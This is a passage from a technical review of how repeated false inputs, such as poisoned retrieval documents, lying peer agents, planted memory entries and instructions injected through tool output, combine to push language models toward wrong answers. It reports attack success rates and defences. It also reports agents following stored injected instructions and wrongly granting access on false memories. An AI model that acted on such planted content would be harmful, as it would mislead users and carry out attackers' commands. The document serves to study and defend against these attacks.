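Suppose the clean probability of the target answer is 0.05 (b = −2.94), the first copy adds 1 to the log-odds, and α = 0.5. Then N* = 2.94² = 8.7, so the ninth copy raises the target answer's probability above 0.5. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

| Copies | Every copy counts in full (α = 0) | Later copies count less (α = 0.5) | Only the first copy counts |
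|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 16 | over 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 25 | over 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Discounting delays the change of answer but doesn't prevent it. A firmer prior delays it much more. With a clean probability of 0.001, the tipping point in the middle column rises from 9 copies to 48.

A second source can lower the tipping point. Bigelow and colleagues combined examples with *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. At moderate strengths, steering shifted the log-odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contained. If another injected error similarly added 1 to the log-odds, it would raise the target's probability only from 0.05 to 0.13 on its own, but would lower the tipping point from nine copies to four. They did not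 test whether text from another channel behaves like steering.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including a psychopathic one. The prompt contained 0 to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant's yes-or-no answers matched the persona, and the researchers measured the probability that the next answer would also match. The full formula, which includes a term for steering, predicted these probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 and the tipping points with one of 0.97. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples.

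Bigelow and colleagues calculated these correlations from predictions for steering strengths they had left out of the fit. But the fit included every number of examples, so this is a weaker test of whether the formula can predict the effect of adding more. The examples also answered different questions, and five different answers that fit a persona are stronger evidence of that persona than one answer. Whether the same formula describes five copies of a single claim is an open question.

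### From one poisoned document to five

Experiments on poisoned documents come closer to that case, because all the documents support the same false answer. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of poisoned documents for 100 general-knowledge questions. GPT-3.5-turbo read the 50 passages that a search step ranked highest. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) ran a similar test on 150 questions about UK building rules. It used LightRAG, a system that retrieves passages and also builds a graph of the things they mention and how these are related.

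The table shows results in percent, with no defence applied. The figures from He are averages over two halves of the question set, with three answers per question.

| Poisoned documents per question | Bin Munir and colleagues: target answer given | He: false value replaced the correct one | He: correct value missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.3 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 47 | – | – |
| 3 | 54 | 16.2 | 47.8 |
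| 4 | 64 | – | – |
| 5 | 66 | 24.2 | 61.1 |

The zero in the first row is puzzling. If the log-odds had risen as gradually from one document to two as they did from two to five, a single document would have succeeded on about 40% of the questions. Bin Munir and colleagues don't explain the jump. It is unlikely that one false document is generally harmless, since one was enough in He's test and in more than half of the research reports in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

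Success seems to level off after four or five documents. In a smaller run, with 6 to 20 poisoned documents, it was between 48% and 56%. That run had only 25 questions, so each rate has a margin of error of about 20 points, but a steady climb towards 100% would have been visible. (The defence that the paper proposes kept success at 10% or less in both runs.)

Varying the wording of the false claim made little difference. Bin Munir and colleagues placed five poisoned documents at the top of the context for 30 questions. The attack succeeded on 70% of the questions when the documents shared a template and on 67% when each document worded the claim differently, a difference of one question. Rewording might have helped the attack by making the documents look independent, but a test this small could miss a moderate effect in either direction.

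In He's results, every answer already cited the poisoned passage when there was only one, so extra copies did not help by making the search step more likely to find one. Going from one poisoned passage to five raised the poison's share of the cited passages from about 22% to 42%, but the number of legitimate passages cited also rose, from about 3.5 to 7. Since the false passages did not displace the correct evidence, the extra success came from what the model did with the passages after retrieval.

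The two right-hand columns of the table show that, with five passages, 61% of answers lacked the correct value but only 24% gave the false value instead. The adoption rate alone would therefore miss most of the answers that lost the correct value. The log-odds of losing the correct value rose by 0.44 from one passage to three and by 0.54 from three to five, so these results show no sign that later copies have less effect. With 150 questions, however, these increases are too uncertain to rule out the formula.

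Another complication in counting copies is that one false document can reach the model more than once. LightRAG writes descriptions of the things and relations in its graph from the documents it has indexed, and these descriptions enter the prompt along with the passages. He found that the poison also reached the prompt through these descriptions.

### The balance between false and true copies

Adding another copy of a false claim may affect the answer less than changing the ratio of false copies to true ones. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations of a retrieval system on 100 matched pairs of questions from two datasets. The system searched one poisoned database, one poisoned and one clean database, or two poisoned databases. The second database repeated the legitimate content of the first.

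In an additive regression over all configurations, having a second database lowered attack success by 4.4 percentage points, and poisoning it raised success by 6.2 points. By these estimates, attack success is only 1.8 points higher with two poisoned databases than with a single poisoned one. The system with two databases contains both the false and the true content twice, so their proportion stays about the same. The coefficients are averages over very different configurations, and Pereira and colleagues give no margins of error, so there may well be no difference.

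This is what additive log-odds would predict. True and false copies push the answer in opposite directions, so if the two kinds are equally persuasive, doubling both leaves an evenly balanced answer unchanged. A dose curve from one collection may therefore not apply to another, because five false documents will do more harm where only one page states the truth than where twenty do.

### Wrong agents in a group of five

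In a multi-agent system, the agents themselves can repeat a false claim. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent that answered questions after reading the answers and reasons of five others. Between zero and five of those others had secret instructions to argue for an incorrect answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

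With no adversaries among the five opinions, accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Most models also withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply when a third gave the wrong side a majority. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost accuracy steadily from the first adversary onwards. Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five argued against the correct answer. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

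Ko and colleagues compare this with Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. However, adding up the opinions can produce a collapse at three without any special tendency to follow the majority. Each new adversary replaced an honest agent, so the balance shifted by two opinions. Suppose that every opinion moves the log-odds by 1, the adversaries agree with one another, the honest agents are right, and the deciding agent has no view of its own. The probability of the wrong answer is then 5% with one adversary, 27% with two, 73% with three and 95% with four. The largest increase comes between two and three, when the adversaries become the majority.

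An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by adding adversaries while keeping the number of honest agents fixed. If models add up opinions, accuracy should fall gradually, starting with the first adversary. If they follow majorities, accuracy should stay high until the adversaries outnumber the honest agents.

The total number of opinions stayed at five, so extra text is unlikely to explain the collapse. But in a separate test with a single adversary, accuracy fell as the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Tests that add copies of a claim therefore also need neutral filler to control for length.

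The pattern of decline in accuracy as adversaries were added depended on how clear the question was. Some of the social-bias questions gave too little information to single out a person, and the right answer was to say that. On these, the deciding agent's accuracy held up against one or two adversaries and then fell quickly. When the text gave enough information to answer, accuracy began to fall with the first adversary but declined less steeply.

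The deciding agent's choice was reasonable given the information it had. It had not been told that some of its peers were lying, and each adversary wrote its own argument. Three apparently separate opinions out of five are decent evidence when nothing suggests a common cause. But a common cause can be hard to see, as when several agents run on the same model or have read the same false page.

### Weak sources that repeat themselves

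If a model takes the credibility of a source into account, repeating a weak source's claim should not make it outweigh a strong source's claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one fact about the same fictional person, organisation or other entity, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

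The researchers measured the effect of a source by comparing the probability of each version with and without the source's name. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders. Models gave most weight to government bodies, then newspapers, and least to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government bodies and newspapers to both kinds of individual.

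Repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse these preferences. As an invented example, suppose a government table adds 1.0 to the log-odds of its version and a social media table adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the other. With one table each, the model prefers the government's version. If every copy counts in full, three social media tables are enough to reverse that preference. If the effect grows with the square root of the number of copies, it takes seven. A model that ignores repeated copies would keep its preference no matter how many there were.

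The models have no prior knowledge of the fictional facts, so the test isolates how they choose between conflicting sources. The lack of prior knowledge also makes their answers easier to reverse than they would be for a familiar fact like Australia's capital, where what the model already knows supports the correct answer.

Schuster and colleagues also found that further training could make a model discount repeated claims while still favoring some sources over others. The training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

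Repeating a wrong answer is also different from stating that a majority agrees with it. Ravikiran and Vohra's sentence reporting majority agreement had a weak effect, but this is little evidence of what would happen if the wrong answer itself appeared ten times.

### Models that repetition doesn't convince

Repetition does not affect all models the same way. People rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) looked for this effect in four small models playing social media users.

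Each model read five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and every other post appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen, each from 1 to 7. The researchers collected separate ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment to find out whether repetition made a statement more believable or just raised every rating. They used 100 statements and collected 336,000 ratings in all.

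The four models behaved in four different ways.

| Model | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | Raised truth ratings in particular, as in people |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raised ratings of every kind |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raised truth ratings slightly and lowered others |
| GPT-5-nano | Did not change truth ratings; mild scepticism towards repeated content |

In the three models that rated statements as more true after repetition, the increase was larger for statements they rated as less true when unseen. That is worrying for false claims, but part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a statement already rated close to the maximum of 7 has little room to rise.

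The experiment compares statements that appeared five times with statements that never appeared, so it doesn't show whether five appearances have more effect than one. The models also rated statements rather than choosing answers, and a small rise in a truth rating need not change any answer. Still, the result for GPT-5-nano is a good reason not to assume that α, or even the sign of γ, is the same for every model. Weerasekara and colleagues' finding that a second biased cue often weakened the first is another reason.

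Bouleimen and colleagues spread the copies over five successive feeds. Five copies just before the question might have a different effect, because Zhu and colleagues found that false documents were about twice as effective when they arrived late. A fair comparison would keep the number and wording of the copies fixed and change only their timing.

### Copies in a shared memory

When several agents share a memory, one of them can retrieve a false belief, restate it and save it again. A later reader then finds two entries that seem to confirm each other. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this loop. Six agents worked for six rounds on fictional material, and a rule determined which of their claims entered the shared memory. A separate model, the consumer, then answered a question using only that memory. The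 study ran 100 scenarios on each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

When the memory contained a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the consumer repeated the belief in 97% to 99% of the tests. The high rate is less alarming because the facts were fictional and the consumer had no other way to know them. Since a single unopposed entry was almost always enough, further copies could raise the rate only slightly.

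Two other results support this. A majority-vote rule kept out 89% of the false claims from the Llama agents, yet a false belief was available to the consumer 98% as often as with no filter, because one admitted copy reaches the same readers as ten. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicates. Mem0 absorbed 67% of the entries the Gemma agents tried to add and 86% of the Llama agents' entries. The consumer gave the false answer in 32% to 51% of tests with Mem0, depending on the model family, and in 32% to 47% with the ordinary memory. Removing one redundant message to test its influence may also change nothing, because the remaining copies reach the same readers.

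Rules that look for independent support reject too many true claims. One group of rules merged likely copies and required more than one independent source. They admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones, since many true claims also had a single source. The most successful rule accepted only claims from sources labelled as authoritative, and the consumer then gave the false answer in 6% to 9% of tests. That rule depends on correct labels, so reworded copies with a false label could pass it.

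Extra copies of a false claim matter more when the memory also contains the truth. A single competing true belief sharply reduced how often the consumer gave the false answer, but the rate rose back to 42% when the memory held three or more false beliefs beside the true one. The agents' own writing and the admission rules determined how many false beliefs each memory held, so memories with three or more may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern still fits the experiments with databases and groups of agents, in which the effect of another false copy depended on how much true evidence contradicted it.

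## Poisoned memory together with other cues

A false memory entry has to pass through three stages before it can change an answer. The system has to store it, a later search has to retrieve it, and the model has to use it. The end-to-end success rate is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | stored and retrieved)

If a system stores 80% of the false entries it encounters, retrieves a stored entry for 25% of later questions, and the model follows a retrieved entry half the time, the end-to-end rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10%.

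A misleading hint in the prompt can affect the second of these stages, retrieval, because many memory systems select the entries closest in meaning to the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and mentions Sydney, a false stored note about Sydney becomes a better match. The hint then pushes the answer towards Sydney and makes the false note more likely to reach the model.

### How a prompt cue can act twice

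Because of this double role, the combined effect of a hint and a false memory can look strongly super-additive even if the model adds their separate effects in log-odds. The derivation below shows how, using invented numbers.

Suppose the clean probability of the target answer is 0.05. A prompt cue multiplies the odds by 3, and a false memory in the context multiplies them by 8. Together they multiply the odds by exactly 3 × 8 = 24, so the cue and the memory do not interact in log-odds. The probability of the target answer is 0.136 with the cue, 0.296 with the memory and 0.558 with both.

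In a real system, the false entry is in the context only some of the time. If r is the probability that the system has stored the entry and retrieves it, the observed rate of target answers is

r × P(target | entry in context) + (1 − r) × P(target | entry not in context)

Suppose the system stores 80% of false entries and retrieves a stored one for 25% of prompts without the cue, so r = 0.20. The table shows the results if the cue leaves retrieval unchanged and if it raises the retrieval rate to 90%, which makes r = 0.72.

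| | No false memory | False memory |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Cue that leaves retrieval at 25% | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| Cue that raises retrieval to 90% | 13.6% | 44.0% |

Adding probabilities predicts 18.6% for the pair, and adding log-odds predicts 24.8%. When the cue leaves retrieval unchanged, the joint rate is 22.1%, slightly below the log-odds prediction, because it averages over cases with and without the entry in the context. When the cue also raises retrieval, the joint rate is 44.0%, far above both predictions. The interaction in log-odds is then 0.87, so the odds are 2.4 times as high as the log-odds prediction, although the model only added the two effects.

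An experimenter can separate the two explanations by running the test twice, once with the false entry placed directly in the context and once with the whole memory system. The first run shows how the model combines the entry with the cue, and the second shows how many wrong answers users would get. An experimenter could instead run only the whole system and keep the cases where it retrieved the entry, but this is less reliable because the cue may change which questions lead the system to retrieve it.

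### Three stages of a sleeper memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages for false memories about the user, such as a made-up preference for a brand of drink. The attack arrives in a document the assistant reads. The researchers call the result a "sleeper" memory because it has no effect until a later conversation brings it up.

They tested storage separately from retrieval and use, so even a model that rarely stores false memories gets a full test of the later stages. The table shows their results, in percent, for memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters. In these tests, the assistant decided what to store, and a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The last column is the product of the three rates.

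| Model | Stored | Retrieved for a related question | Used once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 78 |

Multiplying the rates at each stage gives almost the same result for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false memory but used fewer than half of those it retrieved, while Claude stored fewer and used a larger share of those it retrieved. A defence at the storage stage could therefore achieve more with GPT-5.4.

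The products are close to the end-to-end rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report for related questions, which range from 41.0% to 73.9%. For unrelated questions, the rate was at most 1.0%. Multiplying worked less well for memories meant to change an agent's actions. The product for GPT-5.4 there is 79%, but no model's end-to-end rate exceeded 66.0%. Multiplying average rates from separate tests can give a misleading result if the memories that are easiest to store are also least likely to be used, or if the tests cover different cases.

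The topic of the question affected both whether the system retrieved a stored memory and whether the model used it. With DeepSeek, the system retrieved 95% of stored memories for related questions and 5% for unrelated ones. The model then used 85% of the retrieved memories for related questions and 6% for unrelated ones. A stored memory therefore had an 81% chance of influencing a related conversation and a 0.3% chance of influencing an unrelated one. The chance for related conversations would be 5.7% if the topic affected only retrieval and 4.3% if it affected only use.

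This supports the derivation's main assumption that one feature of a prompt can act at both stages. However, Pulipaka and colleagues compared different questions, not the same question with and without a cue. A cue could also raise retrieval only slightly for related questions, because the rate already exceeds 90%. The double effect should be largest when the model would retrieve the false memory only with the cue present.

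How often a false memory gets stored depends on the software as well as the model. When a separate program decided what to store, Claude's storage rate fell from 64.2% to 13.6% and GPT-5.5's from 99.8% to 75.0%. The public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude also stored false memories, each in 24 of 25 cases, in a manual check of attacks already known to work.

### The same instruction in five memory systems

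In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested different memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted an instruction in a tool's output during an agent's first task, then observed the agent as it carried out further tasks in the same area, such as banking or travel. The table gives their results in percent.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Followed in all later tasks |
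|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |

The retrieval column includes every later task, even those in runs where the system stored nothing, so the last column is the product of the two before it.

Graphiti and Mem0 have the same overall rate, but they lose the instruction at different stages. Graphiti stored it almost every time, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which often left the instruction out. Mem0 lost the instruction in about four runs out of ten when extracting facts from each session, but usually retrieved it later if it had been stored. A prompt cue that improves retrieval could have a much larger effect in Graphiti than in A-MEM, so the same pair of sources could interact strongly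 in one memory system and hardly at all in another.

These rates are for commands, not false facts, and they depend heavily on wording. When Yang and colleagues optimised the instruction for each memory system, Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the rate at which the agent followed the retrieved instruction rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

An agent that follows a stored instruction may also record having done so, which creates another entry with the same content. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained the instruction included such a later entry with the original wording, and 37% to 63% did with the optimised wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that the original and its copies may reinforce each other. The data fit this, but a more persuasive instruction would increase both copying and obedience even if the copies had no effect.

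### When the memory already holds correct entries

Most of these tests started with an empty memory, but Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent's memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. All five systems then retrieved the instruction less often than in comparable runs without this history. In Letta, retrieval fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never followed the instruction. The agent followed it most often in Memora, in 5.3% of later tasks. Because each run contained many tasks, even this low rate meant that the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45% of Memora's runs.

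Correct entries about the same subject may offer stronger protection than unrelated conversations. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attack was designed to make the agent look up one patient's records under another patient's number. When the agent used GPT-4o-mini and its memory started empty, the false association always entered its context, and it returned the wrong patient's data in 62% of cases. With six correct entries already in memory, two of them about the same patient, the false association entered the context in about 25% of cases, and the agent returned the wrong data in about 6%.

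Sunil and colleagues call the first rate "injection success", but it depends partly on which entries the search retrieves. The search favours entries whose text resembles the question. The false entries mention two patient numbers and the question mentions one, so correct entries about that patient match the question better.

The correct entries also seem to have made the attack less likely to succeed after injection. When injection succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases without the correct entries and about 25% with them. On Llama-3.1-8B, injection success stayed close to 100%, but the attack's success fell from 53% to zero. Sunil and colleagues think the model copied the pattern of the correct examples. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only one pair of patients and one question, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini with correct entries (26.67% and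 6.67% in the results table) would fit as few as 15 trials. The direction agrees with the finding on shared memory that a competing true belief reduces false answers.

### Misleading memories made from true experiences

A memory can mislead without containing a false entry. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separated five ways memory formation can go wrong. In each test, a model condensed a set of experiences into a stored memory and then chose an action. The table shows how often the memory changed a good choice into the intended bad one, as a range across six models answering multiple-choice questions.

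| What the experimenters changed | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| Content: they wrote the misleading memory directly | 20–91% |
| Evidence: they replaced some genuine experiences with invented ones | 19–79% |
| Scope: genuine experiences came from a narrower context than the later question | 47–71% |
| Selection: the memory kept a misleading subset of genuine experiences | 52–84% |
| Order: the model processed the same experiences in a different order | 37–95% |

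The rates cover only questions that a model answered well both without memory and with a clean memory. This removes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, but it gives each model a different set of questions, so the ranges can't be used to rank the models.

The order of the experiences affected the model's choice, and this is the result most relevant to combined errors. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash processed the experiences in random order, it kept the good choice on 77.5% of questions, compared with 42.1% in the order designed to mislead it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 83.5% and 62.4%. A formula that adds up a fixed contribution from each experience would predict the same choice in every order, so the contributions must depend on position or on what the memory already contains. Two experiences can therefore interact while the system is still writing its memory, before anyone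 asks the question.

The size of this effect depends on how the system updates its memory. If the system stores each experience separately and unchanged, the order of experiences has less opportunity to matter at this stage.

### How a hedged remark becomes a confident fact

Saving a tentative claim to memory can also make it sound more certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave memory systems tentative remarks, such as one that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, rewrote all ten test remarks as confident statements that she was an administrator, but a control system that stored the original words never did.

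To test whether the rewriting mattered, Kwon placed different versions of the claim in the context of an agent that decides on access requests. Alice was really only a viewer. The table shows the share of requests the agent wrongly granted, as a range across five models.

| Claim in memory | Wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user who "states" it | 47–81% |
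| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0–40% |
| A user "thinks" Alice is an admin | 0% |

Kwon concludes that the agents respond to how confident the wording is, not to the source. The evidence about wording is strong, since a single word like "probably" cut the rate by at least half in every model. The evidence that the source doesn't matter is weaker. The plain statement already brought all five models to 81%, the highest rate the mix of requests allowed, so an official source could not raise it further. Naming a user as the source also lowered Claude Haiku's rate from 81% to 47%. Sources may matter more when the claim is less certain.

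Rewriting a claim at the storage stage changes how likely the model is to use it later and hides where it came from. Suppose a user says that Sydney might be the capital of Australia, the system stores this as a fact, and the user repeats the remark a month later. The context then contains a prompt cue and a memory that seem to confirm each other, although both came from the same uncertain user.

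This can happen without an attacker. When Alice had been demoted from administrator but the memory was never updated, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the original session included the correction, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none. Each figure comes from only 16 requests.

Kwon also combined the false memory with a directory that gave Alice's true clearance. Three models then made no wrong decisions in 30 requests each. A reliable source in the context can thus completely cancel the effect of a false memory, at least when the model has a clear reason to prefer that source. Since the directory was always right, the test doesn't show what two false sources would do.

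### Evaluator bias and a dose curve that did not replicate

Rewriting can also weaken an error. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, studied evaluators with a bias, such as a preference for long answers. The evaluator chose which answers went into a memory, and a second agent then read that memory while working on new tasks. Liu measured the effect as the distance between the agent's scores with the biased memory and with a clean one.

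For DeepSeek-Chat, the distance was 13.2 when the memory kept the long answers intact and 2.0 when a language model had summarised them. A summary is short, so it removes most of what made the answers biased. But rewriting made Kwon's tentative remarks stronger in storage by removing their qualifications. Rewriting can therefore help by removing the error or harm by removing signs that something might be wrong.

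Liu also varied the share of biased entries from 20% to 100%. For length bias, the effect rose steadily. For bias towards answers that cite authorities, it peaked at 23.0 when 80% of the entries were biased and fell to 16.8 when all of them were. If that decline is real, adding another misleading entry could reduce the total effect.

However, the authority curve comes from a single exploratory run. Fifteen controlled runs showed no effect of authority bias, and Liu says the paper does not confirm it. The falling part of the curve is therefore not evidence that memory becomes less persuasive when every entry agrees. The steady rise for length bias is better supported, but may be specific to an older model. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed no length effect in three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none in one.

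### Planted opinions against the user's own view

In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) tested false memories against the user's stated view and the model's own knowledge. They planted opinions about brands, celebrity rumours, politics and public figures in the memory of a personal agent, through social media comments that it collected.

When the user then asked about one of these topics, the share of answers that agreed with the planted opinion rose from 17.9% with a clean memory to 97.9%, averaged over six smaller models. For GPT-5.5 it rose from 41.8% to 91.0%.

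The researchers also asked agents running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 to draft emails. When the user expressed no view, 93% to 100% of drafts leaned towards the opinion planted in memory. When the user stated the opposite view, GPT-5.5 weakened it in 87% to 100% of drafts, depending on the topic, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 60% of drafts about brands and public figures. GPT-5.5 had been better at resisting planted opinions when summarising emails, but that resistance did not carry over to drafting them.

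If the prompt and the memory pull in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel, one would expect the email to state the user's view less firmly. But the two drafting tests can't show whether the effects add. One counts drafts that lean towards the memory and the other counts drafts that soften the user's position, so their rates aren't comparable. A model might also soften a strongly worded view when its memory is clean, and those cases would have to be subtracted from the second count.

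Ordinary content, with nothing invented, can have a similar effect if the memory is selective. In a separate test with real Reddit discussions, agents expressed the view in question in 45% of cases with an empty memory. The share rose to 55% when the memory held a summary of all the comments, and to 73% when it held only the comments on one side. This is Pan and colleagues' selection problem in a realistic setting.

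### Planted memories against known facts

Seo and colleagues tested false memories against factual knowledge using 200 well-known conspiracy theories about historical events. With a clean memory, the model rejected 94.5% of the theories and supported one. When its memory contained rejections of the theories, it rejected all of them. When its memory instead contained support for them, it supported 28%, rejected 37.5% and stayed neutral on the rest.

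Seo and colleagues interpret this as prior knowledge competing with the memory. That is probably right, but the memory shifted the factual answers at least as much as the political ones when measured in log-odds. Support for the theories rose from 0.5% to 28%, an increase of 4.3 in log-odds. On political questions, where GPT-5.5 had no such firm starting point, agreement with the planted view rose from 31.5% to 94%, an increase of 3.5. Support for the theories remained below agreement on political questions because it started much lower.

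The comparison is rough. One supported theory in 200 is consistent with a true rate of almost 3%, which would reduce the increase for facts to about 2.6. Taking log-odds of averages also hides differences between questions, and the model could stay neutral instead of agreeing or disagreeing.

When the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones, support for the theories rose from 28% to 63%. The claims had the same structure, so much of the resistance must have come from the model's knowledge of the people involved. To check whether the effects of knowledge and memory add in log-odds, we would also need the rate of support for the renamed theories with a clean memory. A false memory about an obscure person or a small company would probably meet as little resistance as the renamed theories did.

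### An error in both memory and conversation

None of these experiments tests a false memory and a separate misleading cue in the prompt in a full factorial design. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns and inserted an error into the assistant's reply in the third turn. The system could then store the error in memory, or the error could shape the user's next question, which another model wrote in response to the assistant's reply.

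The researchers supplied a correct or a false reply to each of these two steps, creating four versions of every conversation: no error, an error in memory, an error behind the next question, and both. They continued each version for 12 more turns on Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B.

With both routes open, the error appeared in the next ordinary reply more often than in the clean version, by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. After 12 turns, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. A direct question about the fact brought out the error more readily, with differences of 94 and 77 points in the first turn. An error can therefore seem to have disappeared from a conversation while it is still in memory, where a related question or hint can bring it out.

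The memory route generally had a stronger and longer-lasting effect than the question route. The interaction between them was mostly negative or close to zero. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the two routes overlap, or that one alone produces the error so often that the other can add little. The second explanation is plausible for the first turns, when Qwen made the error in response to almost every direct question.

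A later part of the study shows the interaction more clearly because the rates are far below their maximum. In tests on Qwen, the researchers repaired the conversation, the memory, both or neither two turns after the error could first spread. They then measured how much more often direct questions still brought out the error than they did in the clean version.

| | Memory repaired | Memory still false |
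|---|---|---|
| Conversation repaired | 0.003 | 0.129 |
| Conversation still affected | 0.053 | 0.178 |

Xiao and colleagues use the four values to compare repairs, but the values also form a factorial design, so the interaction formula applies. It gives 0.178 − 0.129 − 0.053 + 0.003 = −0.001, which means the two effects are almost exactly additive on the probability scale.

The same result could be strongly sub-additive in log-odds. If we assume that the clean version produced the error 1% of the time, the four rates would be 1.3%, 6.3%, 13.9% and 18.8%. Adding log-odds would predict 45% for the last rate instead of 18.8%. Averaging may explain part of the gap, since an error probably survives in some conversations and disappears from others. The published values also have no margins of error.

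The design differs from a test of two injected errors in three ways. There is only one original mistake, because both routes start from the same false reply. The user's next question may follow from the mistake without repeating it, which makes it a weaker and less consistent cue than a sentence that states the wrong answer. The researchers also kept only conversations in which the error had entered the memory.

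The main setup updates a single memory from turn to turn and apparently has no search step that a question's wording could influence, so the super-additive effect in the derivation could not have appeared there. Xiao and colleagues also tested a second memory system, which retrieves the three entries most similar to the question, but they compared the two systems only on how long the error stayed in memory. Testing whether a hint causes a false memory to be retrieved would require that second kind of system and a hint written independently of the stored error.

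## Finding which sources moved an answer

An investigator starts with a wrong answer and has to work out which of several pieces of text in the assistant's context caused it. One test is *leave-one-out*, which means removing one piece at a time, running the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. This works when a single source is responsible. But when two sources favour the same wrong answer and either is enough on its own, the investigator may wrongly clear both.

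### Why removing one source at a time can fail

Suppose the context contains a false memory note and a false claim by the user, both naming Sydney as Australia's capital. Without either source, the odds that the model answers Sydney are 1 to 9, and each source multiplies those odds by 81.

| Sources in the context | Probability of Sydney | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Note and claim | 0.999 | Sydney |
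| Note only | 0.90 | Sydney |
| Claim only | 0.90 | Sydney |
| Neither | 0.10 | Canberra |

Removing either source leaves the answer unchanged, so leave-one-out finds nothing. Removing both restores Canberra.

An investigator who can read the model's probabilities would do better here, because the two effects add exactly in log-odds and removing either source lowers the log-odds by ln 81, or 4.4. But if the claim were a copy of the note and the model gave copies no extra weight, the probability would be 0.90 with one source or both, so removing either one would change neither the probability nor the log-odds.

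Leave-one-out measures only one of two useful quantities. Let v be the probability that the model gives the target answer when the context contains a given set of sources.

- *Necessity* of a source = v(all sources) − v(all sources except this one)
- *Sufficiency* of a source = v(this source alone) − v(no sources)

The table shows three invented pairs of sources. Each pair raises the probability of the target answer from 0.10 to 0.90.

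| How the two sources work | Necessity of each | Sufficiency of each | What to remove to return to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either is enough | 0 | 0.80 | Both |
| Joint: it takes both | 0.80 | 0 | Either one |
| Each adds half | 0.40 | 0.40 | Both |

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

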